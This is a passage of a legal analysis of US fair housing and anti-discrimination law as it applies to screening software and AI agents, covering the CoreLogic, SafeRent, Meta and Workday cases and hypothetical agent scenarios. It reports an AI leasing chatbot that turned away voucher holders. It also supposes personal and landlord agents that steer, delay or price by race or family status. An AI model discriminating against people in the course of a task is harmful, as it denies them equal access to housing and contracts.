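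Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic in 2018. They argued that CrimSAFE disproportionately excluded Latino and Black applicants. They also brought a disability claim because CoreLogic had told Arroyo that she needed a power of attorney to see her son's file, and he was too badly injured to sign one.

At first, the trial court ruled mostly for the plaintiffs. In 2019, it refused to dismiss the case because the screening determined who was qualified to occupy a home. Kelley later relied on that decision. Cohen Milstein's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* reports that in August 2020 the court ruled that both plaintiffs could sue and sent the race and national origin claims to trial. The court rejected the disability claims at that stage.

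After a ten-day trial without a jury, the judge ruled for CoreLogic on 20 July 2023, six days before Kelley's decision. She found that landlords decided for themselves who received the full reports, which records counted, how staff reviewed them, and whether to accept the applicant. CoreLogic's contract made the landlord responsible for obeying housing law, and CoreLogic trained staff to follow the landlord's policies.

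The plaintiffs relied on CoreLogic's documents and on witnesses, not on testers, and some of that evidence supported them. CoreLogic promised in a 2015 sales document that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". WinnResidential had told the human rights commission that it trusted CoreLogic's results and based its decisions on them. One of WinnResidential's regional managers testified that he thought CrimSAFE decided who qualified. The judge did not find his testimony credible, because the manager remembered little of the events and a more senior executive contradicted him.

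She also gave little weight to the sales language because many of the documents using the word "decline" were older and conflicted with later ones. This is one of the less convincing parts of the ruling, since CoreLogic issued the 2015 document only eight months before WinnResidential turned Mikhail Arroyo down. But the report about him didn't use the word "decline" for his criminal record, and WinnResidential's executives could open the full record whenever they wanted.

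### What the appeals court held

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont, ruled for CoreLogic on 20 February 2026 in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The court's grounds were narrower than the summary by Law360, a legal news service, which said CoreLogic won because it had not made the housing decision.

The judges first held that the trial court was wrong to treat whether the Fair Housing Act covered CoreLogic as a preliminary question, because the act doesn't exclude any class of defendant. Courts have applied it to lenders, insurers, town governments and estate agents who discriminate by steering clients to certain neighborhoods. A company can be liable even if it isn't the landlord and someone else makes the final decision.

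Arroyo had failed to prove proximate cause, a sufficiently direct link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. This is part of the first stage of a disparate impact case. In Bank of America v. Miami (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that foreseeable harm is not enough under the act. The appeals court read that decision as generally limiting liability to harm at the first step after the defendant's conduct.

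CoreLogic supplied the software, but WinnResidential then chose the offences and time limits, hid the details from its leasing staff, and rejected Arroyo's application. CrimSAFE found the shoplifting charge only because WinnResidential had set it to search for charges of that kind.

Arroyo argued that making homes harder to get should be enough to make CoreLogic liable for CrimSAFE. The judges answered that many people's actions make homes harder to get, and that Congress did not provide a remedy for all of them. She also argued that CoreLogic could have refused to report old records or charges without a conviction. But federal law lets screening companies report charges less than seven years old, and the judges thought that making a company liable for what landlords might do with lawful information would extend the act too far.

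Her last argument used the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, which applies when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for someone else. For example, an employer can be liable if an unbiased senior manager fires a worker because of a biased supervisor's false complaints. CoreLogic had passed on accurate records that WinnResidential had asked for, so the judges saw no reason to treat WinnResidential as a conduit.

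The court assumed for the sake of argument that WinnResidential's criminal-record screening policies might have an unjustified disparate impact on Latino or Black renters, but it didn't decide whether such screening does. It noted that the policies had not come from CoreLogic. A landlord with the same settings could still lose a disparate-impact case.

The claim about the file also failed. Arroyo sent CoreLogic a copy of the conservatorship certificate without a visible court seal, which the certificate needed to be valid, and she sent another copy without one after CoreLogic explained the problem. The trial court had awarded her son $1,000 plus punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because CoreLogic had demanded an impossible document for several months, but the appeals court reversed that ruling. It also rejected the argument that CoreLogic's rules had a disparate impact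 on disabled people, since the company had never received another request from a conservator. One bad experience is rarely enough to support a disparate impact claim, though it can support a claim of disparate treatment.

The Connecticut Fair Housing Center lost for a different reason. The judges held that it lacked standing, meaning it had not suffered the kind of injury that allows someone to sue in federal court. The Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic, helping applicants and changing its training, which appeals courts used to accept as an injury. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about an abortion drug, that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The Center asked to withdraw from the appeal five months after the hearing, but the judges refused.

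The decision may not be final. Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* lists no petition for rehearing or Supreme Court review, but its latest entry is from 23 February 2026, three days after the ruling. The usual 90-day deadline for petitioning the Supreme Court was 21 May 2026, although the Court can extend it.

### How far the two rulings conflict

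Both courts accept that a screening company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act without being a landlord. They reached different results mainly because they had different facts before them. Kelley distinguished the Connecticut ruling because it followed a trial and concerned a different part of the company's screening services.

| | SafeRent Score | CrimSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what counted against an applicant | SafeRent chose the factors and their weights | The landlord chose the offences and time limits |
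| What the landlord could see | The score and the result, but not the calculation | The full record, unless the landlord restricted access |
| What the landlord could change | The minimum score | Every setting in the grid |
| Whether the landlord relied on the product alone | Yes, according to the complaint | No, according to the trial judge |
| Status of these facts | Allegations | Findings after a trial |

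The two cases may differ less over landlords' reliance on screening results than they appear to. Metropolitan told Louis that it could not override SafeRent's result, and WinnResidential told the human rights commission that it trusted CoreLogic's. The statements are similar, and both landlords had an interest in shifting responsibility to their supplier. Kelley had to accept the first statement as true, whereas the judge in Connecticut heard witnesses and rejected the second. According to the Massachusetts complaint, Douglas's landlord changed its decision after an appeal, so a trial might have shown that Metropolitan could have done the same.

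The difference in who set the criteria is a stronger basis for distinguishing the cases. The Second Circuit stressed that CoreLogic provided accurate records according to the landlord's own choices. SafeRent chose its own weights, and a landlord who can't see how a score treats a medical debt can't exercise judgement about that treatment. A court could therefore follow the Second Circuit's reasoning and still hold SafeRent liable, by treating a landlord who applied the score automatically as a conduit for SafeRent's decision.

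The two courts also disagree about the law. Read strictly, the appeals court's rule about the first step would protect SafeRent too, because the landlord still picks a minimum score and sends the refusal. Kelley was less strict, finding it enough at that stage that the disparity could be traced to SafeRent, "even if housing providers also play a role". The appeals court's ruling binds federal trial judges in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. Massachusetts is in a different circuit, so Kelley's ruling still stands there, but no other judge has to follow it.

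The plaintiffs in Connecticut did not argue that CoreLogic was legally responsible for landlords' decisions as their agent, a theory that a court has allowed to proceed in the hiring case Mobley v. Workday. The trial judge thought they could not have argued this, given the contract and how the two companies worked together.

The two organisations had different claims to standing. The Massachusetts charity helps individual voucher holders find and secure flats, whereas the Connecticut group worked mainly on advocacy and education. The charity said that it had to spend more staff time on each client whom a low score excluded. Kelley accepted this as an injury in 2023, a year before the Supreme Court tightened the standing rule. The charity might well have passed the stricter test, because its position is closer than the Connecticut group's to that of the housing counselling group that the Supreme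 Court allowed to sue in 1982.

Earlier cases show that evidence from testers can help establish that someone is liable even if they don't make the final decision. In Cabrera v. Jakabovitz (1994), the same appeals court largely upheld a jury verdict against landlords and an estate agency in New York. Their brokers had told Black testers that no flats were available and white testers that some were. The judge in Connecticut distinguished that case from CoreLogic's because the brokers had themselves reduced the number of homes that Black renters could find.

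### The Harbor Group chatbot

In September 2023, Open Communities, a fair housing group in the Chicago suburbs, sued the landlord Harbor Group Management and the software supplier PERQ over an AI leasing assistant. According to the complaint, the assistant automatically turned away people who wanted to pay with a housing voucher. Illinois had banned discrimination based on source of income at the start of that year. Open Communities also argued under federal law that refusing vouchers disproportionately excluded Black renters.

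The case settled in early 2024, before any court had ruled on whether the chatbot's replies were unlawful, but it is the one in this group that most resembles an audit of a provider-side agent, because the alleged discrimination took place in the conversation itself. CrimSAFE flagged a record to a member of staff, who then spoke to the applicant, whereas a chatbot's reply that a building takes no vouchers turns the enquirer away directly.

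Evidence for the state claim is also easier to collect. If a landlord's software refuses vouchers in writing, anyone who enquires, including a tester, has a record of the policy, and the claim doesn't depend on how the software treated anyone else. The federal claim is harder to prove because the plaintiff has to show that voucher holders among the likely applicants are disproportionately Black, and that the refusal to take vouchers is what excludes them. The court in Chicago never had to decide whether a plaintiff could show this, or how to divide responsibility between a landlord that may have set the rule and a supplier whose software communicated it.

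### The Meta advertising cases

Renters can't enquire about a flat if they never see it advertised. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica bought a housing-related advertisement on Facebook and were able to hide it from users whom the site had linked with Black, Asian or Hispanic people. Two years later, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups tested Facebook by posing as advertisers instead of renters. They set up a fictitious property company and placed advertisements that excluded families with children, among others. Facebook settled with the groups in 2019 and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode.

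This did not address Facebook's own choices about who sees an advertisement. The audience an advertiser selects is usually far larger than the budget can reach, so Facebook's algorithm predicts who is likely to respond and shows the advertisement to them. Even if the advertiser selects everyone in Chicago, the people who see it may be mostly white.

The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over this system in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The department described the case as its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged disparate treatment and disparate impact. It covered the targeting options, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and the algorithm that delivered the advertisements. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether any of this was illegal.

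Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed but a trivial sum for the company, so the changes to its products mattered more. It stopped letting housing advertisers use its tool for finding similar users, and it built a system that compares the people who see each housing advertisement with the people eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 65% of those who have seen the advertisement so far, the system adjusts delivery to reduce the difference of 15 percentage points. Meta agreed that by the end of 2023 the difference would be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81%. An independent reviewer checked the results, and the court's supervision was due to last until June 2026.

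This measure takes the advertiser's choice of audience as given. If a landlord advertises only to people in a mostly white district, Meta's system can match that audience perfectly and the advertisement will still reach few Black renters. But the measure has an advantage over the SafeRent settlement because it sets a numerical target for the outcome and requires continuous measurement, whereas SafeRent's model had to pass validation before the company could use it for voucher holders.

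In Equal Rights Center v. Meta, filed in February 2025, a Washington, D.C., civil rights group alleges that Meta shows advertisements for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and those for public universities disproportionately to white users. The group sued under the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws, and a local judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025. The claim against SafeRent also survived a motion to dismiss, but under different laws.

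The complaint draws on a 2024 academic audit by Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann. They bought pairs of advertisements, one for a for-profit college and one for a comparable public university, and aimed both at the same racially balanced audience at the same time. Meta's system showed the for-profit colleges' advertisements to a larger share of Black users. The advertisers' targeting was identical, so it couldn't explain the gap. The pairs were less closely matched than two rental enquiries that differ only in a name, because the advertisements were for different colleges and users may have responded to them differently. But the plaintiffs object partly to Meta's reliance on such differences, because its algorithm uses predictions of who will click to decide who sees an opportunity at all.

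## Who is liable when a personal agent discriminates

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because US law doesn't treat software as a person. Someone who suffers discrimination has to sue the agent's user, the business that deploys it, a listing platform or the developer. No court appears to have decided a discrimination claim about a personal agent, so the likely answers about liability come from the rules on human agents and from cases about older software.

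### The user

Vicarious liability means being legally responsible for someone else's wrong without being at fault oneself. The leading housing case is Meyer v. Holley, a unanimous 2003 Supreme Court decision (available on FindLaw). The Holleys, an interracial couple, alleged that a salesman at the real estate agency Triad had kept them from buying a house in California because of race. They sued the salesman, Triad, and David Meyer, Triad's president and only shareholder.

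The Fair Housing Act doesn't mention vicarious liability. The Court reasoned that a housing discrimination claim is in effect a tort claim, and that Congress expects ordinary tort rules to apply unless it provides otherwise. Under those rules, a company is liable for what its agents and employees do within the scope of their authority. Triad could therefore be liable for its salesman's conduct, but Meyer could not be liable merely because he had the right to control the salesman, since the salesman worked for the company and not for him.

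HUD set out its own version in a 2016 rule, *Quid Pro Quo and Hostile Environment Harassment*, which despite its title covers every kind of housing discrimination. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *24 CFR §100.7* (2016), a person is directly liable for:

- their own discriminatory conduct;
- failing to correct discrimination by an employee or agent that they knew or should have known about;
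- failing to correct discrimination by a third party that they knew or should have known about and had the power to stop.

A person is also vicariously liable for an agent or employee, whether or not they knew what was happening.

The rule was still in force in September 2026, when a copy of HUD's *24 CFR Part 100* listed it. HUD's plan to delete its disparate impact test would not change it. Even if HUD repealed the rule, *Meyer* would remain precedent. The Court based that decision mainly on tort law, though it also deferred to HUD's reading, a practice it abandoned in 2024.

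Vicarious liability probably does not extend to software. HUD defines agents to include every person whom someone else has authorised to act for them, according to A. J. Johnson Consulting Services' *Liability Under the Fair Housing Act* (2017). The Fair Housing Act's list of persons includes individuals, companies and associations, but not computer programs. Powell notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of agency law that courts often follow, treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them.

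The user is still liable. If the agent is a tool, a landlord who uses it to reject a family has rejected them personally, just as if the landlord had sent a letter. The landlord is directly liable, and this liability may be stricter than liability for a human agent, because the landlord can't argue that a tool exceeded its authority. Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's bad advice by calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will use such arguments to limit their liability.

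The tool theory is hard to apply when the plaintiff has to prove intent. If a human letting agent turns a family away out of prejudice, the law attributes that motive to the landlord. With a software agent, only the motives of the landlord and the developer's staff could count, and perhaps none of them wanted to exclude families. A court could avoid the problem by asking only whether the family would have received a different answer if they had no children, as in Bostock, but no court has settled this for AI agents.

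A home seeker is much less likely to be sued than a landlord, because the Fair Housing Act regulates people who sell, rent out, finance or advertise homes, or help others do so, not people looking for homes. But Section 1981 applies to both sides of a contract, so a car buyer who told an agent to offer Black sellers less could be liable.

### Exemptions for small owners

The Fair Housing Act exempts some small owners from most of its rules. One exemption covers rooms and apartments in a building with space for no more than four households if the owner lives there. It doesn't depend on how the owner finds tenants, so an owner who uses an AI agent can still qualify.

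The other exemption covers a single-family house that a private owner sells or rents out, provided the owner has no more than three such houses. An owner who wasn't the last person to live in the house can use the exemption for only one sale every two years. The owner loses the exemption by using, "in any manner", the services of a real estate broker, agent or salesman, or of anyone in the business of selling or renting dwellings.

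An owner who uses an AI agent might keep the exemption, because "agent" appears between "broker" and "salesman", so Congress presumably meant a human estate agent. An owner who has a general assistant draft replies to enquirers isn't obviously different from one who uses a word processor. But the owner might lose the exemption if the company behind the software is in the business of selling or renting. The act puts a company in that category if it has provided sales or rental services as an agent in two or more transactions within a year. A company whose leasing product answers enquiries and books tours for thousands of owners could easily fit that description.

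An owner probably keeps the exemption when using a general assistant such as Muse but loses it when using a specialised leasing service. No court appears to have decided either point. A cautious owner should assume that the exemption is gone once a listing site's agent starts dealing with applicants, particularly if the company that owns the site also holds a broker's licence, as Zillow does.

Even an exempt owner can't publish discriminatory advertisements or statements. An agent breaks this rule if it writes "no children, please" to a prospective tenant, but might not break it by ignoring her. Section 1982 also forbids intentional racial discrimination by any owner, however few homes they rent out, and some states have much narrower exemptions than the federal act. California exempts people who share their home only if they have a single lodger.

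### The business that deploys the agent

A property company is usually the easiest party to hold liable because it chooses the product, writes the instructions and can switch the agent off. If it lets homes for other owners, those owners may be liable too. In Walker v. Crigler (1992), a federal appeals court held the owner of a rental property liable for discrimination by its manager.

HUD's rule on failing to correct discrimination matters most after an audit. A company that learns of a gap and does nothing may be liable even if a court sees the software supplier as a third party rather than the company's agent. How much control the company must have is open to argument. In 2021, the full Second Circuit refused to hold a landlord liable for one tenant's racial harassment of another, partly because landlords have limited control over tenants. A landlord has far more control over its leasing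 software than over its tenants.

The company can try to recover its losses from the supplier by contract, but that may not work in housing cases. In 2010, the Fourth Circuit stopped an apartment company from making its architect cover its liability for inaccessible buildings, reasoning that a landlord who could shift the whole cost would have less reason to obey the law. Other circuits may not agree, and the case didn't involve software.

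### Listing platforms and Section 230

A platform has a defence that the others mostly lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect the service for material that it helped to create "in whole or in part".

The leading housing case is about Roommates.com, a website that matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them. It also asked what they wanted in a flatmate, and used the answers to decide which listings each person could see. Fair housing groups in California sued.

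In 2008, the full Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect the site's compulsory questions, because the site had written them, or its filtered search, because the site had designed it to hide listings according to users' answers. The statute did protect an open comments box in which users wrote whatever they liked. The test was whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. An ordinary search engine that finds whatever words a user types would not be making such a contribution.

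The site still won when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2012. The judges held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover the choice of a flatmate, so the site's questions were lawful. They read "dwelling" as a complete living unit, partly because regulating who shares a kitchen and bathroom would raise constitutional doubts about the right to choose one's close companions. A person who asks an agent to find a female flatmate therefore probably doesn't break the federal act. The 2008 ruling on Section 230 still stands.

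Applied to AI agents, the 2008 test protects a platform that only displays a landlord's statement that a building takes no vouchers. It offers little protection if the platform's own assistant writes that statement, because the company has then helped create it. Section 230 also does not fit a claim that an assistant replied late or demanded a larger deposit, because such a claim concerns the assistant's acts rather than someone else's words.

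Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects rankings. In 2024, the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and therefore unprotected, but in 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking of posts. A housing platform that sorts landlords' listings for each user could win in one circuit and lose in another. If it sorts them by race, or by something it knows is a proxy for race, it looks more like Roommates.com than a search engine.

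### The developer, and Mobley v. Workday

The most important case on developer liability is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a company whose software screens applicants for employers. He got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied, in the middle of the night. Mobley sued Workday in 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

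In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday argued that it was only a software supplier. Federal employment law mainly binds employers, but it defines an employer as including "any agent of" one. Judge Rita Lin, who sits in a federal trial court in northern California, held that a supplier can be an agent in this sense if employers hand over one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat an automated delegate differently from a human one.

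Lin gave two examples of software companies that wouldn't count as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because the program takes no part in the choice. An email provider isn't an agent merely because an employer uses it to send rejections. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

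Lin also raised a hypothetical at the hearing in which a supplier secretly designs its software to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable in that case unless the supplier was liable as an agent.

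Mobley still lost his claims of intentional discrimination. He argued that Workday knew about its tools' unequal effects, but Lin held that knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it. Only the disparate impact claims survived. Lin also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. She found that the complaint plausibly described a uniform policy that affected all the applicants (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025, Lin added applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had since acquired.

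Workday did little better in 2026. In March, it argued that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims over age, and that courts no longer have to follow the EEOC's contrary view. Lin rejected this argument, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Lin did dismiss one applicant's disability claim, because nothing suggested that the software could detect her cancer or asthma. By June, the plaintiffs had added an allegation that such tools can infer illness from signs like medical leave, and Lin let the claim continue.

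The June ruling also allowed claims under California law. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin disagreed because the state's supreme court had held in 2023 that a business acting for an employer can be directly liable for its own conduct. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, people outside California can bring these claims too, since Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state.

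Lin then refused to let Workday appeal the age question before trial (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). The case remains "far from a final merits decision" (Fellows, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, 2026). No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and no appeals court has approved the theory that Workday is an agent.

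In *Algorithm as Agent* (Stanford Law Review, September 2026), Chang argues that the theory will survive the government's retreat from civil rights guidance on AI because Lin never relied on that guidance. Congress left "agent" undefined in employment law, and the Supreme Court gives such undefined words their traditional legal meaning, which no federal department can withdraw.

That traditional meaning is hard to apply to Workday, because an agent must be subject to the principal's control and employers can't see how Workday's software decides. Chang replies that control needs only a right to give directions, which employers keep because they can change settings, override results or cancel the contract. But this argument would also cover many ordinary vendors, since almost any business customer can cancel a contract, and under Meyer a right to control isn't enough by itself to make someone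 an agent. The argument is stronger when combined with Lin's point that the employer has handed over a decision.

Chang bases liability on how much of the decision the software makes. A supplier of a plain candidate database isn't an agent, but a supplier that only recommends candidates is one if recruiters nearly always follow its advice. A company that publishes a model's weights isn't an agent of the employers who run the model, because it has no agreement to act for them. California adopted a similar approach for employment in October 2025, when it defined agents to include those who exercise an employer's traditional functions through automated systems.

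### Why the theory carries over to housing only in part

Mobley needed the agent theory because employment law wouldn't otherwise have covered Workday. A renter doesn't need it to reach a similar defendant, since the Second Circuit held in the CoreLogic case that the Fair Housing Act excludes no class of defendant. A renter also couldn't copy the argument directly, because the act has no equivalent of the phrase that defines "employer" to include an employer's agents.

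A renter has to prove a direct enough link between the developer's conduct and the harm. CoreLogic won because the landlord chose the settings and then made its own decision. The agent theory could help a renter when the landlord hands the decision to a developer's system, because the system's rejection is then the landlord's rejection, and the landlord makes no separate decision between it and the harm. A developer is fairly safe if its product applies the landlord's criteria but not if the product supplies them, which is consistent with both Lin's spreadsheet example and the Second Circuit's reasoning.

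The theory doesn't help when a seeker-side agent harms its own user. Mobley was a third party affected by decisions that employers had delegated to Workday. A renter whose agent steers her delegated the search herself, so she gains nothing by proving that the person who delegated is responsible for the agent's conduct. The duty of loyalty that human agents owe their clients would serve her better, but no court has decided whether an AI developer owes that duty to users.

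Some scholars would use agency law as a model for new rules instead of applying it directly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes making the companies that design, deploy and supervise agents liable for foreseeable harm, with a higher standard for agents built for one field. Under that rule, which is not current law, the developer of a leasing agent would have to take more care to avoid housing discrimination than the developer of a general assistant.

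### Blaming the AI in California

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The rule applies equally to AI developers, landlords and private individuals selling household goods.

AB 316 prevents a landlord from arguing that the agent decided by itself, but the landlord can still argue that the supplier changed the model without notice. Defendants may also dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to someone else's share of the fault. The law doesn't create a right to sue, and plaintiffs must still prove intent to discriminate where a statute requires it. As a state law, it also doesn't control the defences to a federal claim, even if the plaintiff brings state and federal claims in one lawsuit.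 It is not yet clear how courts will apply it to discrimination.

### A landlord's agent that answers some applicants late

A mother asks a building's leasing agent for a viewing and hears back two days later, after the flat has been taken. A childless applicant with the same income gets an answer in four minutes.

A renter whose inquiry is delayed after she mentions a child could sue the property company under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids refusing to negotiate with families or giving them worse terms or services. If repeated paired tests show that mentioning a child causes the delay, her claim is disparate treatment. If the software puts large households at the bottom of the queue because they take longer to sign a lease, her claim is disparate impact. She could also sue the software supplier if its own scoring model sets the order of the queue in every building. If the property company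 itself told the agent to refer questions about children to staff, the supplier has a good defense under the CoreLogic ruling.

The company's strongest defence is that the delay had nothing to do with children, for example because her message arrived after the office closed and needed a reply from a person. If the flat had still been available, the company could also have argued that she lost nothing. Courts have not decided whether a slow reply from software violates the act when nobody refuses anything. If the landlord lives in the building and it has no more than four flats, the federal claim probably fails, because silence is not a discriminatory statement.

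### A renter's agent that suggests only certain areas

A Black renter asks her personal AI agent for a two-bedroom flat, and it suggests flats only in districts that are mostly Black. A white user with the same request and history gets suggestions across the city. No landlord has done anything wrong, so the natural defendant is the agent's developer.

HUD's rules forbid restricting a person's choices because of race in a way that tends to perpetuate segregation, and courts have applied the Fair Housing Act to estate agents who steer their own clients. The renter could also try a claim under Section 1981, which protects the benefits of an existing contract. She has a contract with the AI agent's developer if she pays for the agent, but she would have to prove that the discrimination was intentional. Her neighbours might have a claim even if she doesn't complain, since the Supreme Court ruled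 in 1979 that a Chicago suburb and its residents could sue estate agencies over steering.

The developer would argue that it sells a general assistant, not a housing service, and that every home remained available to the user on any website. This is its best defence, but it is weaker for a company that advertises apartment hunting as a use of its product, as OpenAI does for Dots. Section 230 would probably not protect the developer, because the model wrote the suggestions. The terms of service may require private arbitration, in which case a court might never decide whether the Fair Housing Act covers general-purpose agents.

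If the agent got its suggestions from a listing site, the renter could sue the site as well. The site has little risk of liability if it returned every matching flat, but if its own assistant picked the districts, its legal position is much the same as the developer's.

### A seller's agent that quotes different prices

Suppose a man selling a used car lets an AI agent answer buyers, and the agent quotes Black buyers $600 more than white buyers. The Fair Housing Act doesn't apply to car sales, but a Black buyer could sue the seller under Section 1981 or 1982. The buyer could also try to sue the agent's developer, arguing that the developer interfered with the right to contract on equal terms.

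The seller and the AI company have the same strong defence: they never intended race to affect the price. Mobley's intent claims, including one under Section 1981, failed for this reason. A 1982 Supreme Court decision further weakens the buyer's position. The Court held that construction companies that hired through a union weren't liable under Section 1981 for the union's racial discrimination, because they hadn't intended it and the union wasn't their agent. A private seller has even less control over Meta's or OpenAI's software than those companies had over the union.

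The buyer's best reply is the reasoning in Bostock. Until a court applies that reasoning to software, a buyer is most likely to have no federal remedy when the seller hasn't noticed the agent's pattern of discrimination. A seller who notices the pattern and keeps using the agent is easier to sue, since a jury could infer that he approved of the discrimination.

The outcome depends on the seller and the product. If a car dealer's agent set the price, state civil rights law might apply or the Federal Trade Commission might act. If an owner were renting out a house instead, a renter given unequal terms would have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, unless the owner was exempt. Even an exempt owner would be subject to Section 1982 if the difference in terms was racial and intentional.

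### Two agents that agree worse terms

A renter's agent and a landlord's agent negotiate a lease, and neither the renter nor the landlord reads the exchange. The renter, who is Black, pays a deposit of two months' rent, while a white renter with the same finances, using the same product, pays one month's.

The lease probably still binds the renter. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A discrimination claim is therefore her main way to get the money back. She could sue the landlord and its software supplier under the Fair Housing Act for unequal terms, sue her own agent's developer under the theories that apply to steering, or sue all of them.

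Each defendant's strongest defence is to blame the other side. The landlord would say that its agent made everyone the same opening offer and that her agent conceded too quickly. Her developer would say that the landlord's agent made no concessions. AB 316 allows this argument because it still lets defendants present evidence of other people's share of the fault. Replaying the negotiation with one agent replaced by a fixed script could show which agent reacted to her race. If each reacted a little and the gap came from the combination, she would have to persuade a court that either agent's contribution was a direct enough cause, and no court has considered that question.

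If one company runs both agents, as Meta can when a Muse user writes to a seller on Facebook Marketplace, it can't blame another developer, but it can still blame its users' instructions.

The renter has one further claim against the landlord, which doesn't depend on whose agent reacted to race. Letting software bargain separately over every deposit is itself a practice, and she could challenge it for its disparate impact if Black renters pay more on average as a result. She could propose one published deposit for everyone as an alternative.

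## Using test results in court and in regulation

Harbor Group's leasing chatbot told a renter, Elizabeth Richardson, that the landlord would not accept her housing assistance, and she complained to Open Communities. According to Open Communities (2024), the group spent months investigating what the chatbot said about vouchers at more than 100 properties, then sued with Richardson. The settlement gave the group two years of monitoring. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that Harbor Group agreed to report voucher applications and denials in eight states. The software supplier, PERQ, agreed to restrict its bots' replies for all its clients.

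Fair housing groups can also act without going to court. The National Fair Housing Alliance reports that the groups that tested Tenant Turner won their settlement after filing a federal administrative complaint in May 2024. Groups must file a complaint with HUD within one year of the discrimination, or a lawsuit within two. Filing with HUD avoids the federal courts' rules on standing, which have become a serious obstacle for groups that test, but it depends on HUD's willingness to investigate.

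### Whether a tester has an injury

Anyone who sues in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury, but testers don't intend to rent the homes they ask about. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman (1982). Staff at two apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia, repeatedly told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that they had no vacancies, but told Kent Willis, a white tester, that they did. The Fair Housing Act forbids falsely telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable. The Court held that this gives everyone a right to truthful information about availability. Coleman could therefore sue over the false information she received, even if she had expected it. Willis could not sue on this basis because staff had told him the truth.

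No court appears to have decided whether the same reasoning covers invented applicants and AI leasing agents. An employee of a fair housing group who types an enquiry and reads a false reply is in much the same position as Coleman. The employee may not belong to the group that the invented name suggests, but the provision concerns the reason for the false reply, and its wording doesn't require the recipient to belong to that group.

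The claim is weaker if a program sends 800 enquiries and nobody reads the answers until the analysis. The group could argue that it is itself the misinformed "person", since the act's definition includes associations. It would be safer for named employees to conduct some conversations themselves. They should also ask directly whether a particular flat is available, because *Havens* protects testers against false statements about availability. A tester loses nothing from a slow reply or a high deposit quote, so these results are more useful as evidence in a real renter's case.

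Some judges doubt that testers still have standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about credit reports, the Supreme Court held that a statutory violation doesn't give a plaintiff standing without concrete harm. *A Standoff* (Cole, 2022) places this decision and *Havens* in conflicting lines of law. In *DeBoard v. Ventry Apartments, LLC*, a federal judge in northern Indiana saw no way to reconcile the two and ruled against a man who had searched the state for apartment complexes that violated the act. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case about a tester of hotel websites but dismissed it as moot in 2023. It hasn't overruled *Havens*, so a tester who receives a false answer about a vacancy still has a strong argument for standing.

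Testers have less protection in ordinary purchases. In 2000, the Seventh Circuit held that job testers couldn't sue under Section 1981 because they didn't intend to take the job. A tester who asks a seller's agent about a used car without meaning to buy it would probably fail for the same reason.

### What changed for organisations

*Havens* also allowed the fair housing group that employed Coleman to sue, because the landlord's false information had impaired its counselling and referral service. *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court abortion-drug case because of which the Connecticut Fair Housing Center lost standing, compared the *Havens* group to a retailer suing a manufacturer over defective goods. The false information had interfered with the group's "core business activities", whereas the medical associations had only spent money opposing a policy.

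Courts have applied this distinction unevenly. Most of the following rulings appear in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2025):

| Case | Court | What the groups relied on | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
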